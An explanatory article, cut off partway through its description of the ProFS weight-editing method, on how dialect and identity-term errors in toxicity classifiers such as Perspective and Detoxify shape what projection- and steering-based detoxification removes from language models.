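# How the choice of toxicity classifier shapes what representation-level detoxification removes

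## Toxicity scores, model representations and what it means to remove a direction

Representation-level detoxification is a family of methods for making a language model produce less abusive text. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes a sentence. These methods find patterns in the numbers that accompany toxic text, then suppress them. Finding the patterns requires examples of toxic and non-toxic text. A toxicity classifier, which is a model that scores how likely people are to find a text toxic, usually labels these examples, directly or indirectly. Some methods use a list of offensive words instead. Both classifiers and word lists misjudge certain harmless language, so these methods may remove more than abuse from a model.

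In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small, early language model. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the model continued with a swear word. When the researchers subtracted one internal pattern that promotes swearing, it continued with "work" instead, though the swear word remained its second choice.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave a detoxified model two versions of a harmless tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. One was in White-Aligned English (WAE), the comparison variety in this research. The other was in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use. It had "sum" for "some", "disrespectin" for "disrespecting", and an in-group form of the n-word where the WAE version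 had "guy". After one detoxification method, the model's continuation of the WAE tweet was still readable, but its continuation of the AAE tweet was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". This is a single sample, and Xu and colleagues did not test projection, the technique at issue here, so the example illustrates the worry but does not settle it.

The other input is a plain sentence, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today," which contains identity terms, or words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the best-known toxicity classifier, used the sentence as a warning in slides on the Data Council site because a naively trained classifier had scored it 0.82 out of 1. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most training comments mentioning such groups were abusive, so the classifier came to associate the words themselves with abuse.

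The n-word in the AAE tweet is a reclaimed slur, which members of the group it targets use without hostility. Detecting Hate Speech's *The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination* notes that some groups use such words to build identity and cohesion. A reader can't tell from the words alone whether they are being used this way or as slurs.

### What a toxicity score measures

Jigsaw's classifier is Perspective API, a free scoring service that opened in 2017. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the people who labelled the training comments used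 a looser rule, under which either rudeness or a likely departure was enough.

Detoxify, built by the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. Unitary's page for one of its models, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists three public Jigsaw competitions as the basis of its training. Detoxify therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues observe. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between the two tools' scores on a set of tweets.

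Both classifiers return a score between 0 and 1. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that each training comment is labeled with the share of raters who tagged it as toxic, so a comment tagged by 6 out of 10 people gets a label of 0.6. The classifier then learns to predict that share for new text. According to Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. A user quoted this explanation on GitHub when asking how to read Detoxify's output.

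A score therefore does not measure severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that readers disagree about. A score of 0.8 also doesn't reliably mean that 8 out of 10 readers would find a particular text toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" 0.83, although every rater in the study found it not at all toxic. Nor does a single score show how much raters disagree. In the same study, all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments, though the sample deliberately favoured contested ones.

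Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treat it as one in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw calibrated it, adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real corpus resembles. Both can be right, because the probability depends on how common toxic text is. On an evenly split set, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of four to one that a text is toxic. In a corpus where one text in twenty is toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves the same way, the odds become 4 × 1/19, a probability of about 17%.

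Most detoxification methods need binary labels, so someone has to choose the score above which text counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues set this threshold at 0.5 for prompts. Their dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web with Perspective scores, and it has become a standard test of how toxic a model's continuations are. Most Perspective users choose a higher threshold, between 0.7 and 0.9, according to Jigsaw's statement in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. A copy of Perspective's documentation on ModsysML's site recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for machine-learning researchers who filter data, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. A harmless sentence that scores 0.6 is therefore labeled toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, and a method that trains on the labels cannot recover this difference.

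### Representations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each. The vector is the model's representation of the text at that point. GPT-2 medium uses 1,024 numbers per token and passes them through 24 layers. Each layer reads the current vector and adds something to it, which *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) writes as

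h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h_ℓ is the representation after layer ℓ. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A representation is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. A direction is an axis in that space, and it need not line up with any one of the 1,024 numbers. Several directions together span a subspace, as two lines on a tabletop span its surface. Much of this research rests on the hypothesis that models encode recognisable concepts along directions, so that the dot product of h with the right direction v indicates how strongly the concept is present.

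One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's representation as input instead of the text. In the usual form, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) sets out, the probe computes P(toxic | h) = σ(w·h), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the output matches the labels, and w is then a candidate toxic direction. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 Jigsaw comments, holding back a tenth for validation, and reached 94% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with the labels, so wherever annotators had marked harmless AAE as toxic, repeating the mistake would raise a probe's accuracy.

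### Projection and steering

Projection deletes the part of a representation that lies along a chosen direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the matrix P = vvᵀ picks out that part, and

h' = (I − P)h

is what remains, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For a subspace, P is the sum of vvᵀ over perpendicular directions that span it.

Suppose a model's representations have two dimensions, where the horizontal axis tracks insult and the vertical axis tracks African American English (AAE). Real models don't come with such labels. An insulting AAE text sits at h = (2, 1) and a friendly AAE text at (0, 1). If the toxic direction is exactly v = (1, 0), projecting it out moves the insulting text to (0, 1), which removes the insult but keeps the dialect. The friendly text does not move.

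Now let the labels be biased, so that the direction tilts towards dialect: v = (0.8, 0.6). Then

I − P = [0.36, −0.48; −0.48, 0.64],

with a semicolon between the rows. The friendly text, which had no insult in it to remove, moves from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.64) and loses about a third of its dialect coordinate. The insulting one goes to (0.24, −0.32). How far the directions tilt in real models is an empirical matter, and most of the dispute turns on it.

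*Null It Out*, a 2020 paper on hiding protected attributes from classifiers, proved that projecting away a linear classifier's weights removes all the information that the classifier used. It also states that no comparable projection disturbs the distances between representations less. But the guarantee is relative to the classifier, so if the classifier used dialect to predict toxicity, the projection also removes the dialect information it used.

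Researchers can also apply the projection to a model's weights. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) replace a weight matrix W with (I − P)W. Since a layer's contribution is W times some input, the edited layer adds nothing in the toxic subspace, whatever the text. They edit the weights once and then run the model as usual. Other parts of the network can still add to the same directions unless someone edits them too. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) applies the approach to a newer model, Qwen3-4B.

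Steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the representation while the model generates:

h' = h − αd,

where d is the direction and α sets the strength. Take the untilted direction d = (1, 0) again, with α = 2. The insulting text moves from (2, 1) to (0, 1), just as under projection. The friendly text moves from (0, 1) to (−2, 1), because steering subtracts the same amount whether or not there was anything to subtract. Projection has no such dial, and a text with no component along v passes through untouched. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, which is why Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, class them as internal-level methods and restrict them to models with open weights.

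### Checking what a direction holds and what its removal costs

A vocabulary readout is a quick guide to what a direction encodes. It lists the tokens whose output vectors have the largest dot products with the direction. For Lee and colleagues' probe direction, the top tokens are almost all obscenities, while those for another toxic vector in the same model include "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense". The list shows only a handful of roughly 50,000 tokens, so a direction that also encodes some dialect could still have only swear words at the top of its list.

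Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it didn't write; lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe direction, the mean Perspective score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.56. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, though, so the small rise is reassuring about encyclopedic prose but doesn't show whether the model got worse at predicting AAE tweets.

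A model can "get worse" at AAE in several ways. It may stop producing AAE and answer an AAE prompt in WAE or in nonsense. It may model AAE less well when users write it, and so misread their messages. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers might then have to switch to WAE to get decent service. It may also avoid a topic in any dialect. Their example is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

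These losses can occur separately. One method in Xu and colleagues' study generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic, which changes what the user sees but leaves perplexity the same because the underlying model is unchanged. Conversely, a model that has become unlikely to produce a word also assigns it low probability when a person has written it, so perplexity rises even if the model still understands the sentence. Testing comprehension would require asking the model to do something with the AAE text, such as summarise it or answer a question about it. The difference between producing a word and understanding it matters particularly for slurs, since a developer might want a model that never uses one unprompted but still understands a message that contains one.

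Critics of projection expect such losses because the labels are biased. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that errors in the classifiers "will propagate into the detoxification process". Uppaal and colleagues hold that toxicity occupies a subspace separate from the directions that carry context and general language, and that projection can therefore remove it without removing the rest.

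## Dialect and identity errors in toxicity classifiers

The argument against projection starts from the premise that the labels are biased, so it matters which text classifiers misjudge and how often. Researchers have recorded both false positives, where a classifier marks harmless text as toxic, and misses, where it fails to flag abusive text. Classifiers tend to produce false positives on African American English (AAE) and on sentences that name minority groups, yet they often miss hostility towards the same groups when it contains no slur. Both error rates vary considerably with the classifier and the test text.

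### African American English

The best-known measurements come from Twitter. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in the first collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The tweets had no dialect labels, so Sap and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) from its words. Other researchers had built the model from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data.

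This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Sap and colleagues then trained a neural classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. Among tweets not labeled "offensive", the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in WAE as offensive. The second classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of WAE tweets as abusive.

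Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on WAE tweets, agreeing with 94.3% of the labels compared with 87.5%. Its accuracy on AAE could be this high despite its false-positive rate only if at most about one in eight of the AAE test tweets lacked the "offensive" label. When most tweets have that label, a classifier that calls nearly everything offensive will agree with most of the labels. The false-positive rates are also calculated against the crowdworkers' labels, so they leave out cases where the classifier repeats a crowdworker's mistake.

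Sap and colleagues also queried Perspective in December 2018. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two training collections. In random tweets from two larger collections, not selected for offensiveness, the correlations were only 0.056 with AAE and 0.042 with African American authorship, probably because most ordinary tweets in any dialect contain nothing that the classifier scores as toxic. If so, the bias is concentrated in tweets with particular words and spellings, and a dataset rich in those words will contain far more of it than everyday AAE does.

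Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets. They trained the same type of classifier, a logistic regression on words and short phrases, separately on five sets of labelled tweets. They ran each version on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in WAE. The table gives one label from each dataset.

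| Source of the training tweets | Who labelled them | Label | AAE tweets flagged | WAE tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 17 terms | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Same search, mostly new sample | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Search for terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced hate-speech lexicon | US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
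| Search for ten keywords and phrases | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Random tweets, plus negative tweets with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism in the first dataset was the only label applied more often to WAE tweets (0.3%) than to AAE tweets (0.1%).

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that these ratios could in principle reflect a real difference between the two groups of tweets, because nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets for abuse. As a partial check, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", most of the gaps narrowed and two reversed. The classifier trained on the third dataset, for example, classified 57.8% of the AAE tweets and 64.5% of the WAE tweets as hate speech. But among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the fifth dataset classified 7.4%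 of AAE tweets and 2.7% of WAE tweets as hateful. A few frequent words therefore account for much of the disparity, though not all.

The gap persisted when Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a much stronger language model than either earlier team had. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, they trained RoBERTa-large on the fifth dataset and ran it on 12,000 tweets from people who had reported their own race. It flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. This comparison doesn't require guessing race from words, but treating the gap as bias still assumes that the two groups write toxic tweets equally often.

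The studies so far mostly concern classifiers that researchers trained for the purpose. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, along with three tools that score sentiment. They used 500 tweets, the captions of 634 YouTube film reviews and transcripts of 181 spoken interviews. They measured dialect by counting expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech with more than 1,800 entries. Perspective gave the top-scoring fifth of tweets with at least one of these expressions a score of 0.55 or more, compared with 0.25 or more for the top-scoring fifth of tweets with none.

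Resende and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how a score changes with one feature of a text while the others stay fixed. For tweets, the coefficient for AAE expressions was 0.22 with Perspective and 0.18 with the original Detoxify. The coefficients for swear words were 0.86 and 0.95, so both tools responded about four or five times as strongly to swearing as to AAE expressions. For the interviews, the AAE coefficients were 0.33 and 0.18, respectively, so the effect extends to speech, where speakers don't choose how their words are spelled. The results did not change materially when the researchers excluded every utterance with a swear word.

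However, the dictionary distinguishes AAE from WAE only roughly. AAE tweets contained an average of only 1.49 of its expressions, compared with 1.04 for WAE tweets. In the interviews, white speakers from Ohio used slightly more of them per interview than African American speakers did. Many entries must therefore also occur in ordinary WAE, so the coefficients partly measure something other than dialect.

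Comparing two versions of a sentence isolates the effect of dialect better, though it can't show how common the error is. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. The original Detoxify scored them at 0.03 and 0.76. The second version contains no slur, swear word or identity term, so its higher scores must come from the nonstandard spelling or the missing "I". At a threshold of 0.5, Detoxify would label the second version toxic, but Perspective would not.

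### Identity terms

Jigsaw found the other well-known error in its own work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. To find out how general the problem was, they built a synthetic test set by taking template sentences with a gap and filling the gap with one identity term after another. Since nothing else in the sentence changes, any difference between two scores must come from the term.

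The method takes little effort and is precise, but its results hold only for the terms and sentences it includes. A classifier could pass a test built from a list of identity terms and still misjudge "I saw his ass yesterday", which contains none.

Jigsaw first rebalanced the training data by adding harmless text that mentions the affected groups. Google's *3 ways to help mitigate bias toward LGBTQ+ people* gives developers the same advice. Jigsaw then ran a public competition on the problem, a degree of openness that Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. Besides overall performance, the competition scored classifiers on how well they separated toxic from harmless comments that mentioned a given group, and on whether they gave harmless comments about the group lower toxicity scores than toxic comments about other things.

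These measures did not eliminate the error. Resende and colleagues tested several versions of Detoxify, including "Unbiased", which Unitary built to reduce this problem. The original Detoxify gave "You're white" 0.88 and "You're black" 0.97, so it treated both as insults. The Unbiased version gave them 0.25 and 0.89. The score for "You're white" fell much more, which widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.64. Perspective gave them 0.25 and 0.43. This is only one pair of sentences, and either could be hostile in some conversations.

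Swear words can cause more false positives than identity terms. In the tweets that Zhou and colleagues used, the toxic label had a correlation of 0.67 with the presence of swear words and only 0.04 with the presence of identity terms. Their classifier wrongly flagged 65% of harmless tweets that contained a swear word and 10% of those that contained an identity term. Unitary warns in its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, that Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Because many people swear casually in everyday speech, a classifier can heavily penalise a community's language even if it doesn't respond to the community's name.

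### Sampling bias and annotation bias

Sampling bias comes from which texts enter the training data, so it can occur even when raters label every text correctly. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments from one site, of which 1,000 are toxic, and 100 comments contain the word "gay". People on the site mostly use the word as an insult, so 60 of those 100 are toxic. The odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9 overall but 3 to 2 if it contains "gay", which is 13.5 times higher. A classifier trained to match the labels will give the word a large positive weight. In an abusive comment, other words usually also raise the score. In "I am a gay man", the other words are neutral, so the weight on "gay" determines the score.

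Rebalancing helps with identity terms because it makes them almost uninformative about toxicity. For example, adding 500 harmless comments that contain "gay" lowers the toxic share among such comments to 60 in 600, or 10%, which is close to the share in the whole dataset. A classifier trained on the rebalanced data should therefore give the word little weight.

Dialect can enter the same way. Abuse is rare on Twitter, so researchers look for it by searching for offensive words. Some of those words are ordinary in AAE. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets that Davidson and colleagues used and in 0.15% of the WAE tweets. Searching for such words therefore collects many AAE tweets, nearly all containing a word that raters tend to mark as offensive. The dataset contains far fewer AAE tweets about everyday subjects such as work or the weather, so a classifier trained on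 it may treat other features of the dialect as signs of offence.

Annotation bias comes from the raters, who usually see a tweet without its author's identity or the conversation around it. A rater who doesn't know that "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE reads the phrase as an insult and marks the tweet as offensive. The classifier then learns from a wrong label. Adding more examples of the same kind won't help, because raters will misread those too.

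Sap and colleagues tested this explanation in their 2019 paper with an experiment on 1,351 tweets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 33.1% for those who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those who knew the likely race. Workers who saw only the text said the tweet offended them personally in 26.9% of ratings, compared with 18.0% for those who knew the likely race. The smaller change with dialect was not statistically significant.

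The tweets' text was the same in every condition, so the raters' assumptions must account for part of the original labels. But the experiment probably overstates how much knowing the dialect alone changes ratings. The added instructions also told raters that certain words, including the n-word ending in "-a", are considered harmless in AAE, which nearly gave them the answer. Sap and colleagues note that raters may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

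Raters' beliefs matter as well as their knowledge. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans about their own attitudes and had them rate 15 posts of three kinds: harmless AAE, swearing without a target, and anti-Black statements without slurs, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (correlation −0.51). They were also slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist (correlation 0.09), but no belief predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts.

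In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained swearing or slurs. Conservative raters and those with more traditional values did find AAE posts more offensive. The difference was largest for AAE posts with the n-word ending in "-a", which conservative raters judged considerably more racist than other raters did.

Black and white raters did not differ in how they rated AAE in either experiment, although the researchers had expected them to. Only 13% of participants in the first experiment were Black, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that recruiting more Black raters would not by itself correct the labels. Using specialist raters may not correct them either, since the dataset labelled by activists produced a twofold disparity in Davidson and colleagues' test.

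The two causes need different remedies. Rebalancing the training data leaves wrong labels in place, and correcting labels doesn't help when a group appears mainly in abusive comments. Both causes probably contribute to the bias against AAE, and Zhou and colleagues reduced it more by changing labels than by adjusting the training method. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's raters were, so outside researchers can measure the disparity but can't trace it to the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

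### Hate without slurs

A classifier that relies on offensive words will also miss hostility that contains none. The 2021 study by Sap and colleagues includes a small test of Perspective on this point, which the researchers call a pilot. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them falls just short of statistical significance.

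More recent work supports this. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 audit, with the same lead author, which found that the systems it tested under-detected hate against marginalised groups. They systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with some background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs and comments that quote hate speech in order to oppose it. The words a classifier associates with toxicity can therefore appear in harmless text and be absent from hateful text.

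The latest audit, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026), measured both errors together in five openly available systems: a keyword list, a conventional toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen requests to a chatbot. It ran them on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages. One part of the test contains harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, including neutral mentions of minority groups, friendly swearing and replies that condemn hate. The other part contains hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

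The last column of the table gives the probability that a system scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The keyword list gives no graded score, so its figure is the average of its accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences. The results are for English.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
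| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

Individual human annotators reached 0.99 on the same sentences. The conventional classifier, the system most like Perspective and Detoxify, could barely distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones. Changing its threshold would not help, because a higher threshold misses more hate and a lower one flags more harmless text. The larger guard models ranked the sentences much better, but PolyGuard still flagged three in five harmless sentences. These errors persist in current systems, although how large the errors are now depends heavily on the type of system.

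The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so these percentages are far higher than a system would produce on everyday text. The audit did not include Perspective or Detoxify and did not test AAE separately, so it doesn't show whether guard models treat the dialect any better than older classifiers did. The researchers disclose ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in showing that word-based moderation fails. However, the test sentences, models and code are public.

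### Errors across languages

Perspective covers 18 languages, and the same score can mean different things in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. They also cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so any commonly used threshold would have flagged only the English word.

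Sabadin and colleagues found a similar problem in the toxicity classifier they tested. Its typical score for the harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, a typical sentence of this kind would be labeled non-toxic in French and toxic in Portuguese, so labels for a set of texts in both languages would partly depend on each text's language.

Stronger models have not fixed this evenly across languages. The ranking score, averaged over nine of the eleven languages, rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. The larger model missed 77.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi, more than in any other language. It also flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, so an audit that counted only false positives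 would make Hindi look like the language it handles best.

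## How toxicity labels decide which directions are removed

A classifier's mistakes affect a language model only if someone uses its labels to decide what to remove. Detoxification methods use toxicity labels at different steps. Some researchers train a probe on labelled comments. Others build matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and compare how the model represents them, or use a list of swear words to choose among directions they found in another way. Researchers also need a score to tune the method and judge the result, which usually comes from a toxicity classifier. A method that finds directions without a classifier can therefore still depend on one for tuning and evaluation.

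### Masking toxic words

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, looked for toxicity in BERT, an older language model that turns sentences into vectors. They separated two problems that researchers had both called toxic bias. One is a language model's tendency to produce toxic text because its training data contained so much of it. The other is a classifier's bias against identity terms and dialects. They wanted to remove the first problem but needed a classifier to do it, so they also had to keep the classifier's errors from affecting what they removed.

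Wang and colleagues compare each toxic sentence with a copy in which the toxic words are masked. To make the copy, they score the sentence with each word masked and keep the mask that lowers the classifier's toxicity score most. They repeat this until the score falls below 0.25, or stop early if the copy differs too much from the original. In "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think", the procedure masks "idiot". BERT then produces a vector for each version, and the difference between the two vectors is one toxic direction. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, reduces thousands of these differences to a small subspace. Wang and colleagues kept seven directions and projected them out of every sentence's vector.

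The classifier determines, word by word, what counts as toxic. In four randomly chosen pairs, it masked "moron" and "scum", but also "damn" in "all over the damn place" and "oh" in "oh right this is oregon". Wang and colleagues expect the analysis to average out occasional errors. It should do so for a stray "oh", which has no consistent effect across thousands of sentences, but it won't for an error the classifier makes every time. If the classifier always masks mild swearing, the difference between swearing and not swearing becomes part of the subspace.

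With this in mind, they chose the classifier that Dixon and colleagues had trained on rebalanced data. The rebalancing helps with identity terms but probably does little for dialect, because the added text was chosen for mentioning groups, not for being in African American English.

To test the subspace, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BERT's vectors for each of three datasets and counted how many of 1,000 toxic sentences it flagged before and after the projection. The count fell from 834 to 0 for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, from 867 to 14 for Wikipedia comments, and from 890 to 98 for RealToxicityPrompts. People had labelled the two sets of comments, while Perspective had labelled the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. The subspace based on Perspective's labels also transferred worst, leaving 170 of the 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments flagged,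 compared with one for the subspace from Civil Comments. But the Perspective-based subspace came from fewer than half as many sentences, so the source of the labels may not be the reason.

When Wang and colleagues removed the Civil Comments subspace from Wikipedia comments, the vectors of harmless comments changed about as much as those of toxic ones. The average cosine similarity between a comment's old and new vectors was 0.80 across all comments and 0.81 for the toxic ones alone, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the subspace held only toxicity, harmless comments should have changed less than toxic ones. It may also contain something common to all sentences.

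The researchers deliberately generated no text, because converting vectors back to words could have confounded the test. They showed that a simple classifier could no longer detect toxicity in BERT's vectors, but not whether a model's writing would be less toxic.

### A probe and the pairs it helped to write

Lee and colleagues began with labels on whole comments and later generated text. Their probe, which has 94% accuracy on Jigsaw's labels, reads GPT-2 medium's last-layer vectors, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. Its direction w therefore summarises whatever separates comments labelled toxic from the rest in that model.

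They used w to find the parts of the model that promote toxic text. Each layer contains a component called a feed-forward network, or MLP, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the representation:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆.

The value vectors v are part of the model's weights and stay the same for every text, while the coefficients m depend on the text. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in total. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe w, then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions those vectors share. These steps use no new labels, so a value vector counts as toxic only because it points in roughly the same direction as the probe.

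Lee and colleagues then subtracted one direction at a time from the last layer while the model continued the 1,199 provocative prompts. For comparison, they retrained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in a pair more likely and the rejected text less likely. They set the strength of each subtraction to keep perplexity close to the retrained model's.

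| Change to GPT-2 medium | Mean Perspective score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the main direction of the 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Retrain with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

The probe direction worked best of the directions subtracted. The grading may favour it, because the grader was a Jigsaw classifier and the probe direction is the one closest to Jigsaw's labels.

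Retraining with DPO required pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and other researchers have since reused the pairs that Lee and colleagues made. The prompts are sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic continuations by choosing the most likely token at every step. For the toxic ones, Lee and colleagues used PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a technique that attaches a classifier to a language model and pushes the model's activations towards text that the classifier scores highly. It aims for

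p(text | toxic) ∝ p(text) × p(toxic | text),

where the language model supplies p(text) and the classifier supplies p(toxic | text).

The attached classifier was the same probe. For a probe of the form p = σ(w·h), the gradient of log p with respect to h is (1 − p)w. At the layer the probe reads, the push is therefore always along w, and it is strongest when the probe assigns the text a low probability of being toxic. This procedure produced 24,576 pairs.

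The toxic half of this dataset consists of continuations that the probe steered, regardless of whether a reader would find them toxic. Jigsaw's labels therefore influence any method that uses the pairs, even one that doesn't train a probe.

These pairs could reduce or increase bias against AAE. Wikipedia sentences rarely contain AAE, so the pairs don't repeat the sampling bias of the Twitter datasets. But any AAE word that raises the probe's score can appear in the toxic half, and the non-toxic half has little to offset it because continuations of Wikipedia sentences are unlikely to include friendly tweets or casual swearing.

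The halves also differ in how the model generated them. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce bland, repetitive text, and a method that compares the halves could capture that difference as well.

### ProFS

Uppaal and colleagues used 500 of these pairs in ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), their method for editing a model's weights by projection. In GPT-2 medium they edit every layer from the 11th onwards, because earlier layers handle more basic features of language. For each of these layers, the procedure is as follows:

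1. Run both halves of all N pairs through the model and stack the sentence vectors, one per row, into a toxic matrix X⁺ and a non-toxic matrix X⁻. The difference matrix is T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻.
2. Average the rows of X⁻ to get a mean vector μ, and remove its direction from every difference: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²). This step is called centring.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, T = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much of the differences they account for.
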